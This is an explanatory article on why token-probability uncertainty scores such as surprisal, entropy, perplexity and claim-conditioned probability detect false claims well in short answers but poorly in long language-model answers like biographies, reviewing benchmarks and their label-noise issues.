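# Why token-level uncertainty fails to flag false claims in long answers

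## What does a token probability measure?

Token-level uncertainty estimation looks for mistakes in a language model's output using the probabilities the model computes as it writes. The model assigns a probability to each token, or piece of text, it produces, and the hope is that a false name or date will have a low probability. The method needs little extra computation, since the probabilities already exist, and no outside source of facts. It works fairly well on short answers but often does little better than chance on long, open-ended ones, such as biographies.

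### From probabilities to scores

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Models actually predict tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most English tokens are whole words, but the twelve-word German title of one of Einstein's papers splits into 27 tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities sum to one. A program then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Repeating these steps produces a whole biography, and every token picked becomes part of the context for all later ones.

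The textbook's example starts from the words "So long and thanks for". The model gives a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". If the program picks "all", the model then gives 0.77 to "the", 0.17 to "your", 0.04 to "our" and 0.02 to "of" at the next position.

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a token probability:

surprisal = −log₂ p(token | all the text before it)

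Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. "All" has a surprisal of 1.18 bits, "that" would have had 3.64, and a token with a probability of 1 would have zero. Programmers usually see the same quantity as a "logprob", which reverses the sign and uses the natural logarithm. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek return logprobs through their APIs. Raising e to the logprob gives the probability, as *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) explains.

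Token entropy is the average surprisal over all the tokens that could have come next, each weighted by its probability:

H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w), summed over every possible next token w

Entropy is 1.75 bits at the first position, near the maximum of 2 bits for four options, and 1.02 bits at the second. Surprisal depends on which token the model wrote at a position, but entropy does not. If the program had picked "that" at the first position, the surprisal would have been 3.64 bits and the entropy still 1.75. Surprisal and entropy are equal on average if the text is distributed as the model predicts. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) uses this fact to compare them on books and scientific documents. Text sampled from the model's own unaltered probabilities meets the condition by construction.

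The probability of a whole sequence is the product of its token probabilities:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

For "all the" that is 0.44 × 0.77, or 0.34. Since every further token can only shrink the product, long texts have tiny probabilities whatever their quality. Perplexity corrects for this by averaging the surprisal over the tokens first:

perplexity = 2^(average surprisal) = P^(−1/n)

The two tokens "all the" have an average surprisal of 0.78 bits and therefore a perplexity of 1.72. They were about as predictable as a choice among 1.72 equally likely tokens at each step.

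A token score is any uncertainty number computed from these quantities alone. In *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024) computed such scores for single statements inside a biography. They matched each statement to the words that express it, then calculated one minus the product of those words' probabilities, their perplexity, or the highest entropy among them.

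### Probable text and true statements

A token probability measures how likely a token is to come next in a given text. None of the formulas includes a term for whether the resulting statement is true.

*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) uses a coin that favours heads to distinguish three probabilities that a model could give the word "heads" in a sentence about the toss. The first is how often people write "heads" in such a sentence, which depends on their habits as much as on the coin. The second is 1, the ideal probability for a guesser who wants to be right as often as possible and so names the likelier side every time. The third is the real chance that the coin lands heads, perhaps 0.6. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict existing text, pushes the model towards the first probability. Later training that rewards good responses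 pushes it towards the second. Neither stage pushes it towards the third unless the training text happens to report events as often as they occur, which it usually does not. For instance, language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

Token probabilities also depend on how a fact is worded. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* that "The capital of France is Paris" and "It's Paris" state the same fact but receive different token scores.

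Still, it is reasonable to expect probability and truth to be correlated. Much of the training text is accurate, and learning facts helps a model predict it. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a good model asked who wrote *The Origin of Species* should give a high probability to "Charles" and then to "Darwin", because questions in the training text tend to come with their answers.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give a more exact argument, based on calibration. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies, so that 80% of the items it gives a probability of 80% are right. Base models, which have only been pretrained, tend to have calibrated next-token probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, where one letter is the whole answer, the letter's probability is therefore a usable confidence. For free-form answers, Nakkiran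 and colleagues sampled many answers to the same question, grouped those with the same meaning and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If a model were 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them, moving some probability away from its most probable answers would improve its predictions of the training text, and pretraining should already have made such an easy correction. To make this correction, though, the model must in effect estimate, before writing the first token, how likely it is to end up with each answer.

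The experiments supported this. On four datasets, base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated. Models further trained to follow instructions were not, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step before answering. The argument therefore offers limited reassurance about the assistants people use, which have had this further training. It also covers only a single question with one answer, whereas a biography makes dozens of statements whose topics the model chooses as it goes.

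### How experiments decide what is false

Testing a token score on long answers requires judging each statement in them. The usual procedure comes from *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which had three commercial systems write biographies of people with Wikipedia pages, 183 people in all. Annotators split each biography into claims, each a short statement of one fact that can be checked by itself. Other annotators then checked each claim against the English Wikipedia and marked it as supported, not supported or irrelevant. A system's FActScore is the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports, which was 58% for the ChatGPT of the time.

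Each biography contained 26 to 41 claims on average. Whole sentences would have been poor units for fact-checking because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

Research in this area usually treats unsupported claims as false, but a claim can be true even if the source doesn't support it. Min and colleagues deliberately chose to measure support. They check each claim against a source that readers trust, and they assume that the source does not contradict itself and that whether it supports a claim is not debatable. These assumptions fit biographies and Wikipedia fairly well, but Wikipedia is incomplete. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims from Perplexity, a system with web search. In seven cases, the relevant page did not mention the information, though it would be expected to if the information were true. Another three were annotation errors.

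Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so most later studies automate it. A program retrieves passages from Wikipedia and a second language model judges whether they support the claim. *IUQ* (2026) still labels claims in much this way, with GPT-4o as the judge. Min and colleagues' best automatic versions came within two percentage points of the human FActScore for each system. But a test of token scores needs the right label on each claim, and an average can be close even when individual labels are wrong, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims cancel out.

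Fadeeva and colleagues compared automatic labels with human ones on 100 claims from English biographies written by the model Vicuna 13b. The labels agreed 77.2% of the time. About 70% of the claims were supported, so a program that labelled every claim "supported" would have agreed with the annotators nearly as often. The automatic checker accepted the claim that Van Gogh was a pastor, which the annotators rejected, and it rejected the claim that Heisenberg became director of the Max Planck Institute, which they accepted. The human labels are also debatable, since the annotators marked "Sagan was a prolific writer" as unsupported.

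### Ranking claims

With labels in hand, the most common measure of a token score is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It has a simple meaning, which *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (2026) gives for whole responses: the chance that a randomly chosen incorrect item gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Take five claims from an imaginary biography of Marie Curie, with invented scores:

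| Claim | Label | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| She was born in 1867 | supported | 1.4 |
| She died in 1936 | unsupported | 0.9 |
| She studied in Vienna | unsupported | 0.6 |
| She won two Nobel Prizes | supported | 0.3 |
| She was born in Warsaw | supported | 0.2 |

Pairing each of the two unsupported claims with each of the three supported ones gives six pairs. Both unsupported claims have higher uncertainty than the claims about the Nobel Prizes and Warsaw, but lower uncertainty than the claim about the birth year. Four of the six pairs are therefore in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.67.

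AUROC does not depend on how rare errors are, but when errors are rarer, a user checking flagged claims will find that a smaller share of them are real errors. Suppose a score flags 80% of unsupported claims and 20% of supported ones. If half of a text's 1,000 claims are unsupported, it flags 500 claims, and 400 are real errors. If only 100 are unsupported, it flags 260 claims, and 80 are real errors, though its AUROC could be the same. Many studies therefore also report the area under the precision-recall curve, or PR-AUC. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are unsupported, and recall is the share of unsupported claims that are flagged. PR-AUC averages precision over all levels of recall. In the Curie example, precision is 1/2 when a reader going down the list reaches the first error and 2/3 at the second, for an average of 0.58.

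Guessing gives a PR-AUC equal to the share of unsupported claims, so a PR-AUC should be compared with that share. In the GPT-3.5 biographies that Fadeeva and colleagues studied, 10.6% of claims were unsupported and perplexity had a PR-AUC of 0.11, about what guessing would give.

Label errors also affect these measures. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) calculated that random label errors pull AUROC towards 0.5, and that better scores lose more. If supported and unsupported claims are equally common and a fraction r of the labels is wrong, a true AUROC of A drops by about r × |2A − 1|. With 10% of labels wrong, a true AUROC of 1.00 is measured as 0.90, and one of 0.60 as 0.58. The drop is larger when unsupported claims are rare, because many of the claims labelled unsupported are then actually supported.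 Label noise could therefore make token scores look worse than they are, but it does not seem to account for much of their weakness. When Fadeeva and colleagues replaced automatic labels with human ones on their 100 claims, the AUROC of the three token scores described above rose by 0.01 to 0.04.

### Ranking well and being calibrated

A score can be calibrated but useless for finding errors. If 70% of all claims are true and a method gives every claim a confidence of 70%, its calibration is perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. Conversely, halving every confidence makes the probabilities badly wrong but doesn't change the AUROC, because the claims stay in the same order.

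Amit and colleagues found that models with better calibration can be worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. They tested more than 50 models on long tasks with a single computable answer, such as multiplying matrices, which removes label error. Models trained to reason and also prompted to think step by step had the lowest calibration error of any set-up. They also had the largest loss in AUROC, which measures ranking, with a median drop of about 12% relative to ordinary models. Good calibration helps a user estimate how many errors to expect, but the user still needs good ranking to find them.

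AUROC also depends on which claims are ranked together. Amit and colleagues separate macro-AUROC, which pools the claims or other units from all answers, from micro-AUROC, which compares only units within the same answer. For example, a celebrity's biography might have one unsupported claim out of ten, and an obscure person's might have eight out of ten. If a method gives every claim in the first an uncertainty of 0.2 and every claim in the second an uncertainty of 2, the pooled AUROC is 0.85, counting ties as half, even though the method cannot distinguish between claims within either biography. This example is only slightly exaggerated. Min and colleagues found that the share of ChatGPT's claims that were supported fell from 80% to 16% as the people became rarer. A method can therefore get a good pooled AUROC just by detecting obscure subjects, but a reader deciding which sentences of a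 single biography to check needs a good ranking within that biography.

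## How well do token scores find errors in short and in long answers?

Token scores find errors in short answers better than guessing does. How much better depends on the questions, the labels and which tokens are used to compute the score.

### Short answers

*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, from Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4.1, on eight datasets covering trivia, biomedicine, reading comprehension and arithmetic. Each model gave 500 answers per dataset. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, judged the answers and marked 27% of them wrong in the median combination of model and dataset.

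Their method, the Calibrated Entropy Score, takes two numbers from each answer: its average token entropy and its highest token entropy. Villani and colleagues collect the token entropies of many answers judged correct and use them as a reference. They turn each of the two numbers into a rank within this reference and combine the ranks:

score = √(F(average entropy) × F(highest entropy))

F(z) is the share of reference tokens with an entropy of z or less. If an answer's average entropy ranks above 70% of the reference tokens and its highest entropy above 99%, the score is √(0.70 × 0.99), or 0.83. Including the highest entropy helps when the only doubtful part of an answer is one name in an otherwise predictable sentence.

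For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the AUROC ranged from 0.57 on a set of open-domain questions to 0.79 on simple arithmetic problems, and averaged 0.66 over the eight datasets. For GPT-4o-mini, it ranged from 0.62 to 0.74 and averaged 0.68. Plain perplexity came within 0.01 of these averages, so the more elaborate score improved on it very little.

These are modest numbers, but methods that need more computation did no better on the same answers. Among the 17 methods that Villani and colleagues compared, the Calibrated Entropy Score had an average rank of 6.3, and the best method had 6.2. Most methods that sample several answers and compare them were statistically indistinguishable from it. The questions and the labels may therefore be limiting all the methods. On some datasets, only 4% of the answers were labelled wrong. If the judge mistakenly rejected one answer in 50, about half of those supposed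 errors would be correct answers. Villani and colleagues also tested the score on the same answers they used to build its reference. This probably matters little, since a version that ignores the labels when building the reference did just as well.

Single tokens carried very little information about whether an answer was right. In the median experiment, the share of tokens above any given entropy threshold differed by at most ten percentage points between right and wrong answers. Pooling many tokens gives a usable signal. Villani and colleagues prove that, for a suitable threshold, the chance of missing a wrong answer shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. The proof assumes that the entropies are independent and that every token of a wrong answer comes from the distribution typical of wrong answers. The second assumption fails for a biography that mixes true and false statements.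 Pooling all its tokens can show at best that there is an error somewhere, and finding a false date means relying on the few tokens that express it.

*MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025) tested an intermediate case in which short answers have several parts to check. Four small open models answered factual questions in English, French, Spanish and German. The benchmark contains 4,873 answers with 20,751 claims, about four per answer. A program splits the text into claims at punctuation marks and common words such as "in" or "the", so the claims are fragments, much smaller than the full statements in FActScore. In "The first Carolingian king was Clovis", only the fragment with the wrong name should count as false.

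Dentan and colleagues tried five token scores on these claims, including token entropy and claim-conditioned probability, which discounts uncertainty about wording. They concluded that current methods leave much room for improvement. Length can hardly be the problem, since the answers in MUCH average 24.5 tokens. They are short because the prompt, which *MMD-Flagger* (2025) reprints, asked the models to be "very concise and precise".

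The labels are also cleaner than usual. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each judged every claim using a relevant Wikipedia page, and Dentan and colleagues dropped any answer where the two disagreed about even one claim. This removed about a quarter of the answers, which were probably harder to judge than the rest. Token scores might do worse if those answers were included.

### Biographies

*HalluEntity* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) took the same approach to much longer texts. It used the 157 ChatGPT biographies in FActScore that remained after excluding cases where ChatGPT refused to answer. GPT-4o matched the existing labels on claims to the words of each biography, and Yeh and colleagues checked and corrected the result. This gave 18,785 labelled "entities", of which 15% are false. The entities include names and dates, phrases such as "strategic thinking", and even words like "he" and "on",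 which count as true.

The researchers then ran the biographies through 17 open models to get token probabilities. The first version of the paper, *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (2025), gives detailed results for Llama3-8B. An average biography has 120 entities, 18 of them false. The last two columns show what each score would flag in such a biography at the threshold that best balances precision and recall.

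| Score | AUROC | PR-AUC | Entities flagged | False ones among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 0.57 | 0.17 | 74 | 13 |
| Token entropy | 0.57 | 0.18 | 91 | 15 |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.27 | 35 | 9 |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.40 | 31 | 12 |

Surprisal flags 74 entities in the biography, well over half of the total, and finds 13 of the 18 errors. Picking 74 entities at random would find 11. Surprisal's precision is 18%, barely above the 15% for random picks.

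The other two scores take context into account. SAR weights each token's surprisal by how much the meaning of the sentence would change if that token were removed. Focus counts only key words such as names and numbers, adjusts for how rare they are, and passes some uncertainty on from earlier tokens to later ones.

Focus looks much better than the rest, but part of its advantage comes from recognising kinds of words. Names, nouns and numbers are false far more often than prepositions, so a method that ignores prepositions improves its AUROC even if it can't tell a true name from a false one. Yeh and colleagues found that Focus raised many false alarms on named entities. In a biography of the actress Taral Hicks, for example, it highlighted "American" and "A Bronx Tale", both of which are correct. In the later version, they suggest that the films in a list can come in any order, so each title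 has a fairly low probability even if the model has all of them right.

Position within the sentence also makes errors harder to find. Only 9% of the first six words of a sentence are false, compared with 36% of the last six. Surprisal, however, tends to be higher at the start, because a sentence can begin in many ways and becomes more predictable as it goes on. In a biography of the footballer Fernandinho, the scoring model's uncertainty was higher for "Fernandinho began" than for "Shakhtar Donetsk in 2005", the detail at the end of the sentence.

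In most of the six model families with two sizes, scoring the text with the larger model improved the results only slightly, by less than 0.01. The exception was Gemma2, where Focus gained 0.12 in AUROC. All the scores did worst on the most accurate biographies, those with fewer than 10% false entities.

Other kinds of detectors do better on the same labels. *Enoki* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.78 for GPT-5.2 when prompted to find the errors, and 0.80 for a system that extracts facts from the text and verifies them. That system's PR-AUC is 0.55, well above Focus's 0.40, although their AUROCs are almost equal. The labels are therefore good enough to distinguish better methods from worse ones, and label errors alone can't explain why surprisal and entropy reach an AUROC of only 0.57.

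HalluEntity has a serious weakness as a test of token scores, though. GPT-3.5 wrote the biographies, but the probabilities came from other models. The scores measure how improbable the text was under Llama or Gemma, which may have little to do with GPT-3.5's uncertainty when generating it. For example, GPT-3.5 might have given a name a probability of 95% when Llama gave it 2%, or the reverse.

### Models scoring their own long answers

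Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, avoid this problem. Two Llama models wrote both short and long answers, and Obeso and colleagues scored each answer with the probabilities of the model that wrote it. The short answers were to trivia questions from TriviaQA. The long ones came from LongFact, whose prompts ask for as many names, numbers and dates as possible, and from HealthBench, a set of medical prompts. In the long answers they scored every name, date, citation or similar detail that they had labelled. In the short ones they scored only the words that answered the question. An entity's score was always that of its most uncertain token. The AUROCs were:

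| Test | Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity | Llama-3.1-8B, entropy | Llama-3.3-70B, perplexity | Llama-3.3-70B, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (short) | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| LongFact (long) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| HealthBench (long) | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

Every long-form result is lower than every short-form one. If a user relied on the smaller model's entropy and accepted false alarms on 10% of the correct entities, they would catch 86% of the wrong answers on TriviaQA but only 29% of the false entities on LongFact and 25% on HealthBench.

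The TriviaQA figures are also much higher than the 0.72 that Villani and colleagues measured on the same dataset with a similar Llama model. The two studies used different judges and labels, but the choice of tokens probably matters too. Obeso and colleagues scored only the answer, while Villani and colleagues scored the whole response, including any words around the answer. So even on a trivia question, a token score seems to work best when something else has already picked out the words that matter.

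Label noise makes the gap between short and long answers harder to measure, because long answers are harder to label than trivia answers. For the long answers, the AI model Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web and labelled each entity, counting an entity as false if it found too little information about it. A human annotator agreed with its labels on 84% of a sample of 50 entities. When Obeso and colleagues planted known errors in text from Wikipedia, the labelling procedure found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

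By the formula of Amit and colleagues, if true and false entities were equally common, random errors in 16% of the labels would reduce a true AUROC of 0.81 to about 0.71. That would explain nearly all of the larger model's gap between TriviaQA and LongFact. On HealthBench, the same correction would raise the AUROC from 0.65 to only about 0.72, still well below any of the short-answer results. The drop on long answers therefore looks real, but its size is uncertain.

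### Long answers that a program can check

The exact solutions in SALT, the benchmark of Amit and colleagues, remove this uncertainty. Its main analysis covers six tasks:

- multiplying two matrices
- computing a Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of another
- predicting the output of a Python function
- deducing truth values from logical formulas
- listing all the words of some category in a text, such as colours, in order
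- writing the complement of a DNA strand by swapping A with T and C with G

The solutions contain 54,797 items, such as single numbers, words or DNA letters. Some of the tasks are simple but long. The DNA task, for example, needs no knowledge of biology because the prompt gives the rule, but the models got only 38% of the letters right on average.

The models included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. For many of them, the AUROC for individual items within a single answer was between 0.45 and 0.7. At the lower end, the token score was no better than chance at telling a right number from a wrong one in the same matrix. When Amit and colleagues pooled all the answers, scores for whole lines, such as the rows of a matrix, had significantly higher AUROCs than scores for items. The scores could therefore give a user some idea of which rows to recheck, but little help in finding the wrong number in a row.

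Uncertainty about wording or topic can't explain why token scores fail in SALT, though it may well make them less reliable in biographies. If an entry in a matrix is 135, the model has to write "135". It can't rephrase the answer, choose another fact to mention or list the entries in a different order. Obscure subjects can't be the cause either, because the prompt contains everything the model needs.

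The marking probably makes the results look worse than they should, because the program compares items strictly by position. Suppose the correct DNA strand is T G C A T and the model leaves out the G, writing T C A T. All the letters after the first count as wrong, even though the model applied the rule correctly to each of them. Nothing about those letters should make the model uncertain, so its high probabilities for them count against the score. Amit and colleagues tried realigning the answers to allow for shifts, and accuracy rose on every task, especially the logical one. They kept the strict method for their main results because a correct number in the wrong cell of a matrix is still an error. That is reasonable for measuring accuracy, but it means some of the confident errors in SALT are single omissions counted many times.

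Amit and colleagues found no clear relationship across models between accuracy and how well token scores ranked items, as measured by AUROC. On an additional task, finding the shortest path through a maze, the relationship was strongly negative, though they tested fewer models on it. Token scores still ranked items better than asking the models how confident they were. The comparison included a method from Kadavath and colleagues (2022), which uses the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is correct.

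Reasoning improved accuracy but made the ranking worse. Amit and colleagues compared ordinary models with versions of the same size and architecture trained to reason, and also prompted the ordinary models to think step by step. Training a model to reason raised its accuracy by a median of about 78%. The median 12% loss in AUROC mentioned earlier came from combining reasoning training with step-by-step prompting. The paper's main text gives a loss of 23%, so the size of the effect depends on how one summarises it. Prompting alone lowered AUROC by about 2%, and reasoning training alone by about 5%. A 5% loss would lower an AUROC of 0.70 to about 0.67.

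There are at least two plausible reasons for the loss. Reasoning may let a model correct its high-uncertainty mistakes, leaving mostly low-uncertainty ones. The model may also resolve its uncertainty before it writes the final answer, which is the only part SALT scores. If it has already worked out "153" in its reasoning, it may copy that number with almost no uncertainty, whether or not the number is right. Some of the missing signal might then still be in the reasoning text.

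### Errors that follow earlier errors

Models make more mistakes later in a long answer. In SALT, once 15% of the earlier items were wrong, only about half of the later ones were right. This doesn't prove that the early mistakes cause the later ones, since a hard problem would produce both.

To separate the two, Amit and colleagues edited the models' answers on the DNA task. They chose this task because each correct letter depends only on the corresponding letter in the prompt, so editing earlier letters in the answer doesn't change the correct next letter. They cut off a model's answer at some point, replaced correct letters with random wrong ones or wrong letters with correct ones, and had the model write the next letter again. They then compared that letter with the one the model wrote after the unedited text. They ran more than 51,000 trials from about 4,900 starting points.

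Corrupting earlier letters lowered the chance of a correct next letter by 23 percentage points on average, and repairing them raised it by 12 points. The share of correct letters in the whole answer so far had about twice the effect of the share in the last ten letters, so the model was not just copying a recent pattern.

Length also had an effect. With the correctness of earlier letters held constant statistically, the chance of a correct letter fell by 43 percentage points between the start and the end of the longest answers, with nearly all of the drop in the first 67 letters. Amit and colleagues did not vary length experimentally, so this figure is less certain than the results from editing.

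It's unclear how far these results apply to ordinary prose. A model copying a long strand has to keep track of its place, and the letters it has already written may help. Random wrong letters would then make it lose its place, a problem with no close equivalent in a biography. The pattern in unedited answers was also weaker on the Python task, where models coped better with earlier mistakes, and stronger on Kronecker products. Models trained to reason were no more resistant than the others.

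The editing experiment measured only whether the next letter was correct, but another of Amit and colleagues' measurements suggests that confidence does not fall along with accuracy. They used average token probability as the measure of confidence and tracked calibration error, roughly the gap between confidence and the share of items that are right. This error rose from about 0.2 near the start of an answer to more than 0.5 near the end. Accuracy fell over the same stretch, so the probabilities most likely stayed high. If so, a wrong item late in an answer would look about as certain as a correct one near the beginning.

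## How much token uncertainty is only about wording and what to say next?

A model writing a biography usually has many good ways to continue. It can turn to the person's education or career, and it can write "physician" or "doctor" for the same job. These choices spread probability over several tokens, which lowers the probability of the one the model writes, even if it has learned the facts perfectly. If most of the uncertainty in long answers comes from such choices, removing it should make token scores much better at finding errors.

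### Three uncertainties in one distribution

Fadeeva and colleagues distinguish three kinds of uncertainty that a single set of next-word probabilities mixes together:

- Claim-type uncertainty is about which kind of claim to make. After "She graduated in", a model may be torn between a year and a field of study.
- Surface-form uncertainty is about which words to use for the same claim, such as "art" or "painting".
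- Claim uncertainty is about which fact to state. If the model is going to name a field of study, it may be unsure whether to write "painting", "acting" or "sculpture".

Only claim uncertainty is relevant to whether an answer is true. A biography is just as accurate if it gives the person's field before the year or leaves out the year. But a model that spreads its probability over three different fields may well be guessing.

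Suppose a model has written "She was a" and gives these (invented) probabilities to the next word:

| Next word | Probability | Compared with "physician" |
|---|---|---|
| physician | 0.35 | the word itself |
| doctor | 0.15 | same meaning |
| lawyer | 0.10 | a different profession |
| teacher | 0.05 | a different profession |
| member | 0.20 | a different kind of claim |
| native | 0.15 | a different kind of claim |

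The entropy of 2.36 bits splits exactly into three parts. The choice of whether to mention a profession, a membership or a place of origin accounts for 1.28 bits, and the choice between "physician" and "doctor" accounts for 0.44. The remaining 0.64 bits, or 27% of the total, is uncertainty about which profession she had.

Suppose that elsewhere in the biography the model writes a year with a probability of 0.60, and the only alternatives are two other years, with probabilities of 0.25 and 0.15. The entropy is 1.35 bits, all of it from uncertainty about a fact. The model has more factual uncertainty about the year than about the profession, but both plain token scores make the profession look more doubtful, because its token has higher entropy and a lower probability (0.35 against 0.60).

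### How synonyms split probability

Researchers first ran into the problem with synonyms in multiple-choice tests, where a program takes the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a person who wants to submerge himself in water and can use a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup or a puddle. The whirlpool bath is the only sensible option, but a language model also gives probability to strings that aren't on the list, including "bathtub", which is a much more common answer. The more probability "bathtub" receives, the less remains for "whirlpool bath", so "puddle" can end up with the highest probability of the four options.

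The same thing happens with names. GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" when asked for the most populous nation in North America. If "U.S. of A." replaces "USA" among the options, "Canada" gets the higher probability.

Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by dividing the probability of each option after the question by its probability after a neutral text, such as "? the answer is:". A rare phrase can then score well if the question makes it much more likely. With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% on the test that contains the whirlpool question, but lowered it from 57.6% to 53.5% on a test of choosing how a passage continues.

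Competition from synonyms can't always change which answer option ranks first. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) explains that the top option stays first if all the strings outside the list of options together have less probability than the gap between the top two. For example, if the top two options have 0.55 and 0.25, and other strings have the remaining 0.20, the second option would reach only 0.45 even if all those strings were its synonyms.

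Splitting probability among synonyms can distort uncertainty scores even when it doesn't change which answer wins, because the scores compare different claims rather than rival answers to one question. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.55 and synonyms of that answer another 0.20. The answer's total probability is 0.75, but a score that uses only the 0.55 will rank the claim as more doubtful than another claim with a probability of 0.65 and no synonyms.

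### Claim-conditioned probability

Fadeeva and colleagues designed claim-conditioned probability, or CCP, to discount both synonyms and changes of topic. It is the probability of a word's meaning, given that the model makes this kind of claim:

CCP(word) = P(words with the same meaning) / P(words that make the same kind of claim)

This follows from the definition of conditional probability, with the added assumption that each meaning belongs to only one kind of claim. The program computes it for each word in four steps:

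1. Take the ten most probable words at that position, including the one the model wrote. Since many tokens are only parts of words, a short search completes them.
2. Put each alternative in place of the written word and give both versions to an entailment model, which judges whether one text implies, contradicts or is neutral towards another.
3. If the new version implies the original, count the alternative as having the same meaning. If it contradicts the original, count it as the same kind of claim with a different fact. If it is neutral, treat it as a different kind of claim and ignore it.
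4. Divide the total probability of the words with the same meaning by the total for all words of the same kind.

In the example, "doctor" implies "physician", "lawyer" and "teacher" contradict it, and "member" and "native" are neutral, so they are excluded. The CCP of "physician" is therefore (0.35 + 0.15) / (0.35 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05) = 0.50 / 0.65 = 0.77. For the year, every alternative is another year, so none is excluded and the CCP remains 0.60, which now makes the year more doubtful than "physician".

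If the model had written "member", the CCP would have been 1, because no other word in the list expresses the same kind of claim. Any uncertainty about the fact would show up later, when the model names the organisation she belonged to.

To score a whole claim, Fadeeva and colleagues multiply the CCPs of its words and subtract the product from 1. Function words such as "the" automatically count as 1. A claim containing both the profession and the year would have an uncertainty of 1 − 0.77 × 0.60, or 0.54.

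The result depends heavily on the entailment model. Strictly, "She was a lawyer" doesn't contradict "She was a physician", since some people are both. If the entailment model labeled "lawyer" and "teacher" neutral for this reason, the CCP would be 0.50 / 0.50 = 1, and all the doubt about her profession would disappear. If it wrongly labeled "member" a contradiction, the CCP would fall to 0.50 / 0.85 = 0.59, and the profession would again look slightly more doubtful than the year.

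The amount of text given to the entailment model also matters. Fadeeva and colleagues give it only the earlier words of the sentence that belong to the claim. When they included the whole sentence up to the word, the AUROC for Vicuna 13b fell from 0.66 to 0.59, no better than plain probability. The two versions being compared then shared so much text that the entailment model judged many pairs to have the same implication even though they differed in the one word that mattered. Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023) had similar trouble comparing whole answers in *Shifting Attention to Relevance*. When they checked the entailment judgments by hand, they considered about 37% wrong for answers averaging more than 20 tokens.

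### Results on biographies

To test CCP, Fadeeva and colleagues had four models each write biographies of up to 256 tokens for 100 famous people. They scored each biography with the probabilities of the model that wrote it and labelled its claims with the automatic FActScore procedure. The table compares CCP with the best of their three plain token scores.

| Model | Unsupported claims | Best plain score, AUROC | CCP, AUROC | CCP, PR-AUC |
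|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7b | 29% | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Vicuna 13b | 22% | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Jais 13b | 16% | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 11% | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.14 |

CCP improved the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.07. The margins of error are 0.03 to 0.05, so the gain for any one model is uncertain, but the AUROC rose for all four. CCP also beat the plain scores on hand-labelled biographies in Chinese, Arabic and Russian, although the gain for GPT-4 in Arabic was only 0.01. Its PR-AUC is less impressive. For Vicuna it was 0.24, compared with 0.22 for guessing.

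The smaller gain for GPT-3.5 may be partly due to OpenAI's API, which returned only five alternatives per position. Using five instead of ten lowered CCP's AUROC for Vicuna by 0.02.

About half of CCP's gain for Vicuna depended on counting function words as certain, and without that rule its AUROC was 0.63. The same rule did not help plain probability, whose AUROC went from 0.60 to 0.59, so CCP does more than skip unimportant words.

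On the 100 Vicuna claims with human labels, CCP had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.69 for entropy and 0.72 for the automatic fact-checker, which had access to Wikipedia. These comparisons are uncertain because the sample contains only about 30 unsupported claims, which gives CCP's AUROC a standard error of roughly 0.05. The fact-checker is also at a disadvantage because AUROC measures ranking and the fact-checker gives only yes-or-no answers. Finally, these 100 claims were easier than the full set. With automatic labels, CCP had an AUROC of 0.74 on them and 0.66 on all 3,617 Vicuna claims.

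CCP succeeds on some individual claims and fails on others. Vicuna wrote that the British author Marie Stopes died on October 20, 1958. The correct date is October 2, and CCP gave the claim an uncertainty of 0.82. On the earlier claims about Van Gogh and Heisenberg, CCP made the same mistakes as the automatic checker. It gave an uncertainty of only 0.14 to the claim that Van Gogh was a pastor and the maximum of 1 to the claim about Heisenberg's directorship.

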